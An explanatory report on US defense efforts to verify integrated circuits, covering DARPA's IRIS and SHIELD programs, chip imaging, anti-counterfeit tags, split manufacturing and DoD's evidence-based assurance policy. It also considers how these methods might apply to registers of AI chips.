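TRUST relied on the buyer having a trustworthy version of the design at some point in the process. DoD has no such version for most of the chips it buys, because companies sell standard parts with a data sheet and keep the layout secret. In September 2010 DARPA asked for proposals for a second program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), to address this problem. Its objective was to work out what a chip does and "determine unambiguously if malicious modifications have been made".

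*IRIS*, DARPA's page on the program, calls for ways to determine a chip's function without destroying the chip, given only limited specifications. A contractor would have to image the chip, recognize its transistors and other devices, work out how they connect, and infer what the circuit does. DARPA described the connection step as NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method for it that stays fast as the problem grows. A technique that works on a small chip may therefore be far too slow on a large one.

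The final judgement is also harder without a layout, because the examiner can no longer treat every difference from it as suspicious. The examiner instead has to decide whether circuits that the data sheet does not mention matter. DARPA's 2008 paper on TRUST had already noted that FPGAs may contain "private" functions that the manufacturer does not reveal to ordinary users. Such a function could be a factory test circuit or a back door, and its layout alone may not show which. An inspector would be in much the same position if a chipmaker refused to share its design.

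IRIS also covered reliability. DARPA wanted methods of estimating how long a type of chip would last by testing a limited number of samples, and it named four ways in which chips wear out:

- voltage and heat gradually shift the point at which a transistor switches on
- fast-moving electrons damage the transistor's insulation
- the insulation breaks down after long exposure to an electric field
- current pushes metal atoms along a wire until the wire thins and fails

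A chip might fail early because it is counterfeit, poorly made or sabotaged. *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011), an announcement from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, mentions deliberately reduced lifespan as one of the dangers. An examiner who compares circuits could easily miss this kind of sabotage, so these tests address a gap that TRUST left open.

ISI again made the test chips. Its researchers Jeffrey Draper and Matthew French expected to deliver about ten designs in three years. A test article could be a finished ASIC or design files for an ASIC or FPGA, depending on what each part of the program needed. Their report, *IRIS (Integrity and Reliability in Integrated Circuits) Test Article Generation (ITAG)* (Draper and French, 2015), presents the test articles as benchmarks on state-of-the-art processes.

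DARPA gave ISI the work partly because the institute already had a team and laboratories from TRUST. DARPA may also have had few alternatives, since its 2007 request for someone to make the TRUST test chips drew one proposal, compared with 29 for finding alterations. Because ISI supplied the test chips for both programs, confidence in their detection methods depended heavily on how well those chips represented real threats. DARPA's public descriptions of TRUST and IRIS do not report detection rates.

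### The infrared microscope at Crane

The research institute SRI International developed the best-publicized product of IRIS, the Advanced Scanning Optical Microscope. In September 2014, DARPA (2014) announced that SRI had provided the microscope to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana, a Navy laboratory that examines suspect electronics.

The microscope scans a chip with a very narrow infrared laser beam. Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light of wavelengths longer than about 1,100 nanometres, so an operator can shine the laser through the back of a chip, where there is traditionally no metal wiring in the way, and reach the transistors. Instruments of this kind can use the reflected light to form a picture of the chip's structures. They can also show which parts of a working chip are active, because a transistor that is switching slightly changes the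 light it reflects. The beam can disturb the circuit under it as well, and the resulting change in the chip's current gives another clue to what that circuit does. DARPA said the microscope reveals both how a chip is built and how its circuits function, at the level of transistors.

The wavelength of the light limits the resolution, because a conventional lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than half its wavelength. Inside silicon, a wavelength of 1,340 nanometres shortens to a little under 400, so the smallest spot is roughly 200 nanometres across. Neighboring transistors in a leading-edge chip are about 50 nanometres apart, so one spot would cover several of them. Some new manufacturing processes also put power wiring on the back of the chip, which would block much of the view.

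The technology was mature enough for DARPA to hand it to a working laboratory, but DARPA published no detection rate, false alarm rate, circuit size or examination time, so outsiders cannot tell from the transfer how often the microscope finds an altered chip. The announcement was mainly about counterfeits, and the laboratory's uses for the microscope included forensic work on chips that law enforcement had confiscated. In such cases investigators already have reason to suspect a particular part, which is a much easier starting point than a shipment of apparently normal ones.

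*Virtual lab advances DOD's ability to test critical microelectronics* (2014), a DARPA news release, gives a more detailed case from the same year. Crane, the Air Force Research Laboratory and ISI investigated microchips that were behaving erratically, traced the behavior to a precise design fault, and repaired it by altering the circuit with a 1,340-nanometre laser. A focused ion beam, the usual tool for such a repair, might have destroyed the chip. The diagnosis was impressive, but it depended on symptoms from an accidental fault, and a dormant trojan would not have produced any.

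Crane's role grew afterwards. According to a later Department of Defense (DoD) budget document, Crane is responsible for managing DoD's trusted microelectronics strategy day to day. The National Academies reported that DoD planned to improve its laboratories' ability to evaluate chips from fiscal year 2017.

### X-rays and more recent work

X-ray tomography avoids some of the limits of optical imaging. The operator takes X-ray pictures from many angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional model, as in a hospital CT scan. X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than infrared light and pass through the whole stack of wiring. Metal wires stand out clearly from the surrounding insulation, but the tiny quantities of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties are much harder to see. A good model of the wiring may therefore still leave questions about the transistors.

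TRUST had an X-ray team from the start, with members from the Information Sciences Institute (ISI), Stanford University, Argonne National Laboratory and the microscope maker Xradia. DARPA returned to X-ray inspection in a later project called Expose, which ISI describes as the first project of its kind to inspect chips in three dimensions with high-resolution X-ray tomography. ISI gives no figures for resolution, speed or chip size. It also lists a DARPA project called TAG, in which its staff make benchmark trojans and analyze how well other teams detect them. DARPA evidently still saw a need to test detection methods on deliberately altered chips.

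Recent evidence on electron-microscope images is less encouraging. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, published in March 2026, uses images from an earlier public exercise in which human analysts, with help from matching software, compared chips with their layouts. The paper finds an immediate risk for auditors who rely on this kind of verification alone. It adds that stronger imaging and complementary tests may reduce the risk, at a higher cost. The finding applies to images of that quality, and the paper says it does not prove that the alterations it studies are undetectable under all imaging conditions.

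### From 100,000 transistors to 100 billion

A large chip for training and running AI systems has about 100 billion transistors, a million times as many as the test chip in TRUST's first phase. If the time grew in proportion to the number of transistors, DARPA's limit of 480 hours would become 480 million hours. That is about 55,000 years of continuous work for one team, or 55 years for a thousand teams.

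This is a poor forecast, because DARPA chose 480 hours as a limit for the first year of a research program and expected contractors to handle more transistors in less time after that. The 480 hours also include human work, some of which, such as opening the package, takes about as long whatever the size of the circuit.

Imaging alone gives a very different estimate. If the accelerator measures 800 square millimetres and has 15 layers, each pixel must be 5 nanometres wide, and a microscope records 10 million pixels a second, then each layer contains 32 trillion pixels and takes 37 days to image. These are round numbers for illustration, and nobody has reported such an examination. The whole chip would take about 18 months on one microscope, or three weeks on 25 if technicians could prepare the layers separately. At one byte per pixel, the images would fill about 480 terabytes.

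On the same assumptions, imaging the 100,000-transistor chip would take less than a minute. If that is even roughly right, preparation and analysis took nearly all of DARPA's 480 hours, and whether anyone can examine an accelerator depends mostly on how much of the analysis can be automated.

False alarms are the clearest obstacle. DARPA's first target allowed one for every thousand transistors, or at most 100 on the test chip, which an analyst could recheck in a day or two. The same rate on an accelerator would produce 100 million false alarms. An analyst dismissing one every minute, around the clock, would need 190 years. Keeping the total to 100 per chip would require a rate of one per billion transistors.

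Several of these assumptions could be wrong. At 10 million pixels a second, the images may be too noisy for software to read, in which case the microscope would have to run more slowly. Technicians might fail to remove a very thin layer evenly across such a large chip, and a mistake permanently ruins that part of the sample. The transistors in current chips are three-dimensional, so pictures taken from above miss part of their structure.

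An accelerator contains many copies of the same blocks, so software could also compare these copies and flag only the ones that differ for a person to examine. Every copy would still need imaging. To check only whether a particular circuit is present, an examiner could image a small part of the chip. But the circuit is of little use unless it connects properly to the rest of the chip, and tracing those connections would require examining an area well beyond the circuit itself.

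### From one chip to a batch

Destructive examination ruins the chip, so the buyer wants to use the results to draw a conclusion about the other chips. This is possible because the masks determine the shapes on every layer. If one chip matches the layout, the masks that printed it were correct, and other chips from those masks should have the same shapes.

The inference does not extend to a chip from a different set of masks. Even for chips from the same masks, it holds fully only if they went through the same process, because the masks determine where a foundry treats the silicon, but not how strongly it does so or how thick each layer is. A foundry may use more than one set for innocent reasons, such as replacing worn masks, increasing output, or correcting a design error. The buyer has to know which masks and process produced each chip, and usually learns this from the foundry's own records.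 Examination can therefore depend on the same kind of provenance evidence that accreditation provides.

Even chips from the same wafer may differ. In 2007 Collins listed the question of whether all the chips on a single wafer are identical among TRUST's main technical challenges.

If someone may have altered only some of the chips, the buyer has a sampling problem. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* considers a batch of at least 100 smart cards in which a foundry has altered a small subset, and concludes that destroying a few chips cannot clear the batch. If five cards out of 100 are altered, a laboratory that picks three at random and examines them perfectly will still miss all five 86% of the time. In a very large batch, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip, the laboratory would have to destroy 59 chips if 5% were altered, 299 if 1% were,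 and 2,995 if one in a thousand was. The buyer, rather than the foundry, also has to choose the sample, because a dishonest foundry would hand over unaltered chips.

TRUST combined methods to get around this problem. A laboratory could measure the electrical behavior of one chip or X-ray it, then take it apart to confirm that it matched the layout. That chip would serve as the golden chip that the non-destructive methods need. The laboratory could then make the same measurements on the remaining chips and look for any that differed. This would provide some evidence about every chip in the batch, but the laboratory could still miss an alteration whose effect was smaller than the normal variation between good chips.

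## Tagging genuine chips: DARPA's SHIELD program

Even if a laboratory finds nothing wrong with a chip, the company that eventually installs it needs to know that it has received the same chip. Long supply chains make this difficult. In their slides *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, Bernstein, Kane and Lantman (a DARPA program manager and two SRI engineers) give the example of a Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before installation. They argue that global supply chains have made relying on a chain of custody unworkable.

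In February 2014 DARPA launched Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD), a program to develop a tag for genuine parts. The tag was a microscopic identification chip, which DARPA called a dielet, that would sit inside another chip's package. It was meant to authenticate the part, which means showing that it is the one its maker registered. Authentication does not show what circuits the part contains.

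### How a check works

A dielet is about 100 micrometres on each side, roughly the width of a human hair. It has no battery and no electrical connection to the chip it identifies, known as the host. It holds a secret key, an encryption circuit and sensors that record signs of tampering. Nextgov's *DARPA Chip Aims to Secure Electronics Throughout the Supply Chain* (2014) quotes DARPA's original plan for the check, and Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, describe the version that SRI built. Together they give this sequence:

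1. While the dielets are still on their wafer, the maker writes a 64-bit identity number and a secret 256-bit key into each one, and registers both with a server.
2. Later, a buyer holds a reader close to the finished part. Radio waves from the reader power the dielet, which sends its identity number.
3. A phone or tablet passes the number to the server. The server picks a random number, called the challenge, and sends it back to the dielet through the reader.
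4. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key and returns the result, along with its sensor readings.
5. The server decrypts the reply with its own copy of the key. The part passes if this gives the number that the server sent and the sensors show no tampering.

SRI reported that the whole exchange took one to two seconds, including internet delays.

A counterfeiter can perfectly copy a genuine part's printed label, and could probably copy its identity number with a reader, but these copies don't help without the key, which the dielet never transmits. Replaying a recorded reply doesn't work either, because the server picks a new challenge each time. The counterfeiter would have to steal keys from the server, extract one from a dielet, or move a genuine dielet to a different part.

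DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), the program announcement, promised "100 percent assurance" against six kinds of fraud, including clones, unlicensed extra production, failed parts sold as good ones and used parts sold as new. Encryption can detect only some of these. A clone would fail the check because it has no registered dielet, but a used chip from a scrapped circuit board still has its genuine dielet, which would answer every challenge correctly. To detect the reuse, the buyer needs a sensor reading that shows the chip has been soldered before, or a server record that someone installed it years ago. A part that failed its factory tests might also pass the check unless the maker had recorded the failure. A missing dielet is suspicious only if the maker tags every part of that type.

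### Two dielets and a way to break them

DARPA awarded the main contracts in January 2015: $12.3 million to the defense company Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI and $4.1 million to Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, according to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015).

Northrop Grumman and SRI each developed a complete dielet. Northrop Grumman's was 20 micrometres thick and used a 14-nanometre process, according to *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small "Dielets"*. SRI's was 30 micrometres thick and used an older 28-nanometre process at TSMC. Both dielets had a built-in antenna, whereas a conventional radio tag has a much larger external one. Northrop Grumman divided the work among several partners. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) reported that Sandia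 was developing a thin film whose electrical resistance would change at soldering temperatures, and that Georgia Tech was working out how to cut up and handle such small chips. SRI's system used an Android device to control the reader and stored the keys on Amazon's cloud service, according to SRI's slides.

Draper worked on making the dielet break if someone tried to move it. *Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, a poster by Freifeld and Chaparala, describes etching a pattern into the back of a test wafer 10 micrometres thick, leaving only 3 micrometres of silicon in places. Prying the dielet loose should then crack it, or bend it enough to change how its circuits behave. Because the dielet also has to survive being placed in the package, the engineers made and tested many versions of the pattern, some of which were stronger than plain silicon. The poster does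 not give the share of dielets that broke on removal or survived insertion.

Draper also built a sensor that works without power. It stores electric charge on an isolated piece of the circuit, and heat or radiation drains some of it. In tests, each exposure to about 90 seconds above 200°C, which is typical of soldering, lowered the stored voltage. An X-ray dose of 700 rads lowered it by about as much as one of these exposures, and a typical three-dimensional X-ray scan delivers around 20,000 rads. Freifeld and Chaparala concluded that the sensor would certainly detect an attempt to reverse-engineer the host chip by X-ray. They also noted that a quarter of a millimetre of Kovar, a metal alloy, would have blocked all the X-rays in their test, so an attacker might be able to shield the dielet while scanning the rest of the chip. A legitimate inspection would also trigger the sensor, so a laboratory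 that X-rayed a tagged chip to check its circuits would have to record the scan on the server, or the chip would look tampered with afterwards.

### What DARPA wanted and what it got

By September 2015, 19 months after the launch, researchers had made dummy dielets to practise cutting, sorting and placing such small objects, according to DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015). The features the article listed, such as 100,000 transistors and power consumption below 50 microwatts, were still goals.

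By 2018, SRI had put a working dielet in the package of a Xilinx FPGA and completed a successful check. The dielet was the planned size and had full encryption, so it achieved much of what DARPA had asked for technically. Northrop Grumman had planned to deliver 1,000 dielets by January 2018 and then spend a year testing them in real supply chains, with counterfeit parts deliberately mixed in. That trial would have provided the best evidence of how many counterfeits the system caught and how many genuine parts it rejected, but neither Northrop Grumman nor DARPA appears to have published results from it.

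DARPA was testing two prototype dielets in January 2019, according to Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019). Program manager Serge Leef said later that year that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, in *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. Level 6 on DoD's nine-level scale means that a prototype has been demonstrated in a relevant environment. Public accounts contain no detection rate to support the "100 percent" figure from 2014.

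### The one-cent dielet

The best-known claim about SHIELD is that a dielet costs less than one cent. Bernstein, who ran the program at its launch, set this as a requirement in 2014. Leef, his successor, called one cent a target in January 2019. But a few months later he told AFCEA, without giving a breakdown, that the dielet "costs less than one penny", compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices.

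The one-cent figure is plausible for the silicon alone. RFID Journal reported that one 300-millimetre wafer could yield 3.5 million dielets, which comes to $35,000 at that price. A finished wafer from a 14- or 28-nanometre process normally costs much less. The estimate assumes that customers order by the million and that nearly all the dielets work.

It also leaves out most of what a user would have to pay for:

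- *Insertion.* Someone has to make a recess in each package and place a speck of silicon in it without breaking it. Under SRI's proposed arrangement, chipmakers would ship finished products to a separate facility for this.
- *Enrollment.* Each dielet needs its own key and an entry on the server. If this took one second per dielet, a single tester would need 40 days to get through one wafer.
- *Readers and servers.* Every buyer needs a reader, and somebody has to keep the server running and secure for as long as the parts stay in use, which can be decades for a weapon.

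If these costs came to 50 cents per chip, they would double the price of a 50-cent part but add only about 0.002% to the price of a $30,000 AI chip. DARPA had to aim for an extremely low cost because counterfeiters sell cheap parts as well as expensive ones. A register limited to AI chips could use a much more expensive tag.

### Why the dielet did not spread

No chipmaker or DoD program appears to have adopted the dielet in volume. In 2019 Leef was still looking for organizations to take over the technology. He mentioned, without naming them, a large defense contractor considering it for tracking parts, a major new DoD weapons platform, and some chip companies that might license it. DARPA now lists the program as complete. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), a DoD-funded paper, states that companies assembling systems have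 no practical way to screen incoming chips at the scale and speed they need, which would be surprising if tagged parts were common.

DARPA has not publicly explained the lack of adoption, but a plausible reason is that neither chipmakers nor customers had much incentive to invest first. A chipmaker would have had to change its packaging and pay for enrollment before many customers owned readers, and customers had little reason to buy readers until chipmakers sold tagged parts. DARPA recognized part of this problem in its 2014 call for proposals, which said the whole system had to be extremely inexpensive for industry to adopt it. RFID Journal suggested that DoD's rules on tracing parts could make defense contractors the first users. But a contractor can usually trace parts with paperwork, and DoD bought too few chips to persuade the industry to change its packages.

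### From a separate tag to a circuit inside the chip

Some of SHIELD's technology passed to a later DARPA program, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS). In May, DARPA (2020) announced that Northrop Grumman and IBM would use technologies from SHIELD as a starting point for an Asset Management Infrastructure, a planned cloud-based system to manage keys, certificates and tracking data for chips throughout their lives.

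AISS put the security features into the host chip itself. DARPA's program page, *AISS*, describes design software that would automatically generate a chip with one part for its main job and another for security. *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef* (Leef, 2021) describes a server that would record such a chip's unique identity when the chip first receives power, during testing on the wafer. The identity could come from a physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny accidental differences between chips into a different number for each one. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) proposes a similar circuit to protect against cloning and overproduction.

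The SHIELD ideas that carried over were enrollment and tracking on a server. Building the identity into the chip removes the cost of inserting a dielet and prevents anyone from peeling the identity off and attaching it to a different chip. But the designer has to plan for it from the start, and the foundry that makes the identity circuit also makes the rest of the chip and might have altered it. DARPA listed hardware trojans separately from counterfeiting and other supply chain attacks among the problems for AISS to solve, so it evidently did not expect a secure identity to deal with trojans.

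### A genuine tag on an altered chip, and the reverse

Suppose a foundry adds a trojan to every chip in an order. The packaging company, unaware of this, puts a genuine dielet in each package and registers it. Every chip then passes every dielet check for the rest of its life. The dielet has no electrical connection to the host chip, so its reply would be the same whether the host had a trojan, lacked a required governance feature, or matched its layout perfectly. Registration can make matters worse, because a buyer may take a pass as a sign that someone has examined the circuits.

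Bernstein and colleagues suggested extending SHIELD to the factory, such as by attaching dielets to masks and wafers or including the dielet's circuits in the host chip's own layout. They also proposed keeping a secure record of the chip's built-in self-test results. They claimed that these measures could ensure trusted components from an untrusted factory. The measures would give a better record of which masks and wafers the factory used, and the self-tests might reveal a clumsy alteration, though probably not a dormant trojan.

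A genuine chip can fail the check if its dielet cracked during insertion. The reader gets no reply, just as it would from a counterfeit with no dielet. If one genuine part in 1,000 has a dead dielet and one part in 10,000 is counterfeit, about 10 out of every 11 failed checks will involve a genuine part. These rates are invented, since DARPA published none. A buyer can throw away a cheap part that fails, but the owner of a $30,000 chip will want a replacement tag. The issuer then needs another way to identify the chip, or owners could get genuine tags for unregistered chips by claiming that the old tags had broken.

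### What a tag could add to a register of AI chips

A tag would be most useful after other methods had established what a chip contains. Suppose a laboratory takes apart a sample of AI chips, finds the required governance feature in each one, and has good evidence that the rest of the batch came from the same masks and process. The maker tags the remaining chips before they leave a guarded site, and the register records the batch, the laboratory's findings and the owner for each tag. An inspector who finds one of these chips in a data center could check its tag and look up the record instead of sending the chip for examination. If tags are hard to move from one chip to another, the inspector could also notice that someone had swapped a registered chip for an unregistered one.

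Size would be less of a constraint for tags on AI chips than it was for SHIELD. *A Packageless Anti Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub THz Wave Scattering* (2024) describes a tag that reads the random pattern in the glue holding it to an object, so moving the tag should change the pattern. The chip in this tag measures 4.2 square millimetres, which is 420 times the area of a dielet but still tiny beside an 800-square-millimetre AI chip. Route Fifty described another approach, used by the company DUST Identity, which coats parts with diamond dust and records the pattern as a fingerprint.

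Someone would still have to hold the register's keys, which would be especially difficult to arrange between rival states. Inspectors would also need physical access, because a reader has to be very close to a dielet and AI chips usually sit under heat sinks inside servers. If reaching each chip took one minute, checking 100,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours. An identity circuit inside the chip could respond over the data center's network in seconds, but the inspector would need evidence that the reply came from a chip at that site.

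## Using commercial factories without trusting them

DoD needs some chips that are made only in factories it cannot accredit, because leading-edge plants hire engineers from all over the world and sell mostly to other customers. DoD and the intelligence agencies have tried two ways to limit what such a factory could learn about a chip: splitting its manufacture between two factories, and loading its sensitive functions after manufacture. Since 2020, DoD has also worked on a broader method, in which a weapons program collects evidence about the risks to a particular chip and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

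### Splitting a chip between two factories

A foundry first forms a chip's transistors in the silicon (the front end), then adds the layers of wiring that connect them (the back end). Split manufacturing gives these stages to different factories. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, studied the idea in its Trusted Integrated Chips program.

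The designer splits the layout file at one of the lower wiring layers and sends the bottom part to a leading-edge foundry, which may be abroad. The foundry makes the transistors and the finest wires, then ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory, which adds the rest of the wiring. The trusted factory can use older equipment because the upper wires are much wider than the lower ones. But the two factories have to align their layers precisely, and the foundry cannot test a complete chip before it ships the wafers, so each factory can blame the other if the finished chips fail.

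The foundry sees the cells but not all the connections between them, so it cannot copy the whole design or easily work out which cells handle a secret key. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019), an overview of ways to keep designs secret, rates split manufacturing as protecting against the front-end foundry but not the back-end factory. It also cites a variant that does the reverse.

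The protection depends on how hard the missing wires are to guess. If the cut severs 1,000 wires, the number of ways to match up their loose ends has more than 2,500 digits. But an attacker doesn't need to try them all, because design software places connected cells close together to keep the wires short. Suppose an attacker can guess any one wire correctly 90% of the time and needs to identify ten wires around a target. If the guesses are independent, all ten will be right about 35% of the time. A designer can make guessing harder by scattering the cells or moving more wires into the upper layers, but this tends to make the chip larger or slower.

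Split manufacturing gives no evidence that the foundry built the front end correctly. The foundry could make the chip wear out early by weakening transistors all over it, even without knowing what any of them do. The trusted factory might not notice when it adds its wiring on top. The foundry could also get hold of a finished chip, take it apart to learn the missing connections, and alter the next order. Getting a finished chip is difficult when it is inside a missile, but easy when anyone can buy one.

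The two factories could also secretly cooperate to put the whole design back together. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, treats collusion between companies as a separate threat.

DoD has also tried dividing a product into several complete chips. The Navy laboratory at Crane supervises the State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging project, in which Intel and the chipmaker Qorvo develop ways to join separately made chips in one package. A secure factory could make the sensitive chip and a commercial factory could make the rest. The DoD Office of Inspector General describes this as a way to keep the combined product secure. Dividing the product this way protects the sensitive chip from the commercial factory, but the buyer still has no direct evidence about the commercial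 chips.

### Loading the sensitive part later

A factory also learns less if a chip's sensitive functions are added after manufacturing. Many modern custom chips include a programmable area that works much like an FPGA. The factory leaves this area blank, and cleared staff later load the secret functions and data at a secure site.

This approach also eased the export restrictions that make it hard for foreign engineers to work on military designs. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the State Department clarified in August 2019 that these restrictions do not apply to a chip whose defense-specific elements are all still unprogrammed. DoD tried the policy in the second increment of its Military GPS User Equipment program, which develops satellite navigation receivers for the armed forces. The trial was about how to buy leading-edge chips under the export rules and did not test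 whether a foundry could tamper with a receiver undetected.

As with an FPGA, the secrecy makes it harder to sabotage a particular weapon, but the foundry still makes the blank area, the memory that holds the data and the circuit that loads it. Without knowing the secret functions, the foundry could add a circuit that copies the loaded data, or one that shuts the chip down when it receives a certain signal.

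Loading also adds a step that somebody has to protect. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), a guide to protecting FPGAs, covers threats such as an attacker swapping the chip's configuration file or interfering when staff install its keys. A designer could reveal even less to the foundry by combining late loading with split manufacturing, but the buyer would still need other evidence that the silicon matches the layout.

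### Confidence based on evidence

DoD now calls building a case from such evidence "evidence-based assurance". DoD Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), defines it as justified confidence that comes from "a risk-informed, logical evaluation of evidence supported by data". A program must be able to explain why it believes it has dealt with the risks to a chip, and point to the data behind that belief.

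The idea started in a more ambitious form called quantifiable assurance. The director who told industry in May 2020 that the trusted foundry model had failed also said that DoD was adopting "zero trust", meaning it would assume that nothing it buys is safe and validate everything before using it. Taken literally, that would mean examining every chip. A paper from NDIA, a defense industry association, interprets zero trust more practically as a set of principles for deciding how much access to allow based on risk, with several layers of security and continuous monitoring. The paper adds that this requires a way to quantify assurance and an economic reason for companies to do it.

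Quantifiable assurance was DoD's attempt at such a method for custom chips. A program office would analyze the threats to a chip, estimate how serious each one is, plan countermeasures, and justify accepting the remaining risk. Independent evaluators would then check whether the analysis and the plan were complete and correct. Under the 2021 draft policy, the evaluators would come from the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), the federation of DoD laboratories that helps programs assess hardware and software.

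Suppose, for example, that an unaccredited foundry abroad is going to make the encryption chip for a military radio. The program office might produce an analysis like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

| Threat | Chance that someone tries it | Countermeasure | Chance of catching it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the layout file on its way to the mask maker | 2% | Compare the mask data with the approved layout | 95% | 0.10% |
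| The foundry uses masks that add a circuit | 1% | Take apart a sample chip and compare it with the layout | 90% | 0.10% |
| Someone substitutes a different chip during packaging | 3% | Record each chip's built-in identity on the wafer and check it after packaging | 99% | 0.03% |

Without countermeasures, the chance of at least one attack is about 6%. With them, the chance that an attack succeeds is a little over 0.2%. The program office would have to argue that this is acceptable, perhaps because a further check would delay the radio by a year. The evaluators might reply that the table leaves out the ready-made circuit blocks the designer bought from another company. They might also question the 90% in the second row.

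A program that does this kind of analysis has to state its assumptions and can see where more effort would help. Here, better packaging controls would reduce the risk very little. But the total depends on the estimates. If the true chance of an attack by the foundry is 10% instead of 1%, the remaining risk is about five times as high. Nobody can measure that chance the way an engineer measures how often a part breaks, because attacks are rare, secret and deliberate. An attacker may also choose the route with the weakest countermeasure. Detection rates are in principle easier to measure, but DARPA's public descriptions of its chip-examination programs do not give any for a program office to use.

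Much of the other evidence would have to come from the factory. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* reproduces a congressional committee's July 2022 description of the approach, which relies on data and processes that leading chip companies already have. DoD would work with these companies to understand the processes, measure them and turn them into standards. This makes commercial sense because a large foundry tracks its wafers closely to find defects and would lose customers if it let their designs leak. However, the foundry is also a possible attacker and could falsify its records. A buyer would want at least some data that the foundry could not control, such as measurements on chips that the buyer picked.

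### The Inspector General's evaluation

A law enacted in December 2019 required DoD to set, by 1 January 2021, security standards for the chips it buys, and to make sure that its purchases met them from 1 January 2023. DoD had to consult other departments, chip suppliers and the insurance industry. It intended to use quantifiable assurance to meet the requirement for leading-edge custom chips.

In May 2022 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that DoD had missed the 2021 deadline. Work on the new method had begun in earnest only in July 2020. Two weeks after the deadline, the first draft of the standards for custom chips was still in internal review, and by October 2021 DoD had only partly completed the consultations. Officials blamed the late start, the pandemic and the departure of key staff. The law also covered commercial parts, which include most AI chips. The evaluation did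 not examine the separate standards DoD planned for those parts.

DoD's research and engineering office had wanted Crane and the National Security Agency (NSA) to lead the method together. Crane was managing prototype projects, including one in which Microsoft and IBM were developing ways to design chips securely and protect them during commercial manufacture. NSA was to analyze the threats. But in April 2021 the director of NSA's Cyber Security Directorate declined to co-lead, because the agency could not expand its capacity as quickly as the office required. NSA's August estimate of what it would need for a supporting role covered only hardware analysis and assurance work.

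NSA's refusal mattered because the method depends heavily on threat estimates. A program office knows its own chip but has little information about which foreign intelligence services are trying to get into which factories. The Inspector General recommended that DoD either find the resources for NSA to do the analysis or find another organization that could.

The independent evaluation of each chip was also in doubt. JFAC's coordination center receives requests from program offices and looks for a laboratory to take each one. The laboratories belong to different parts of DoD, and each has its own chain of command and process for getting paid. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the laboratories lacked the capacity to meet the requests and that the official in charge of microelectronics had no authority to prioritize them. JFAC's governing documents dated from 2015, before that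 official's post existed. The draft policy would have increased demand by requiring an evaluation for every custom chip.

Reviewers from industry and DoD raised similar concerns in 2021. They questioned whether JFAC could handle all of DoD's custom chips, and some were reluctant to rely on it instead of experts chosen by the program. DoD changed its plan to let a military service name an alternative evaluator. This would reduce the laboratories' workload, but it could make the evaluations less independent, because a service that wants its new radio on time would choose the evaluators who could delay it.

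### Had the old model failed?

Senior officials in the research and engineering office disagreed about the two approaches. The director of modernization had declared the trusted foundry model a failure, and his office's February 2022 comments claimed that quantifiable assurance requires protection against more threats than accreditation addresses. The Deputy Under Secretary who thought the DoD Office of Inspector General had mischaracterized the trusted foundry model was more cautious about quantifiable assurance. In April he wrote that DoD could not plan a transition to it until someone had proved that it provides the required protection. DoD also did not yet know how the new approach would affect the cost, schedule and performance of existing programs.

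These positions conflict less than they seem. The argument that the old model had failed was mainly about access, because no leading-edge plant had joined it. The model may have protected the chips it covered without covering the ones DoD needed most.

The Deputy Under Secretary's demand for proof is harder to answer. Crane's prototype projects were on schedule, but that doesn't show whether the method catches tampering. A direct test would be to alter some chips secretly, as DARPA did in TRUST, and check whether programs that followed the method found them. The evaluation does not describe such a test. His objection also applies to accreditation, because nobody has published a test of how often an accredited chain would stop an insider.

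### Three levels of assurance

Collecting evidence is expensive, and DoD doesn't need equal confidence in every chip. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (July 2022) set out three levels of assurance for fully custom chips and for FPGAs and similar programmable devices. A program determines a component's level by considering how much it would harm the country if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it, and how much the system depends on that component. JFAC's guide for each level describes the threats to consider and countermeasures that the program can put directly into its protection plan.

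Some hypothetical examples show how the grading might work. A custom chip in a tool that diagnoses faults in army trucks might be Level 1. If it failed, repairs would take longer, but the trucks would still run. The encryption chip in a battlefield radio might be Level 2, because an enemy who subverted it could listen to orders and find the soldiers who sent them. A chip that checks whether a command to launch a nuclear missile is genuine would surely be Level 3. But a chip that only dims the lights on the launch crew's control panel could have a lower level, even though it belongs to the same system.

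The guides also grade attacks on factors that include how much access an attack requires, how complex the technology is, how many resources the attacker must spend, how valuable the effect would be, and how reliably the attacker could aim it at a particular target and time (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). NSA calls an attack that is hard to aim or control "blind". An early-wear defect that a foundry put into every chip it made would be fairly blind, since the foundry could not choose which weapon failed or when. A circuit that waits for a coded radio signal would be much easier to aim. This grading presumably lets a program with a Level 1 chip concentrate on attacks that someone might think worth the effort.

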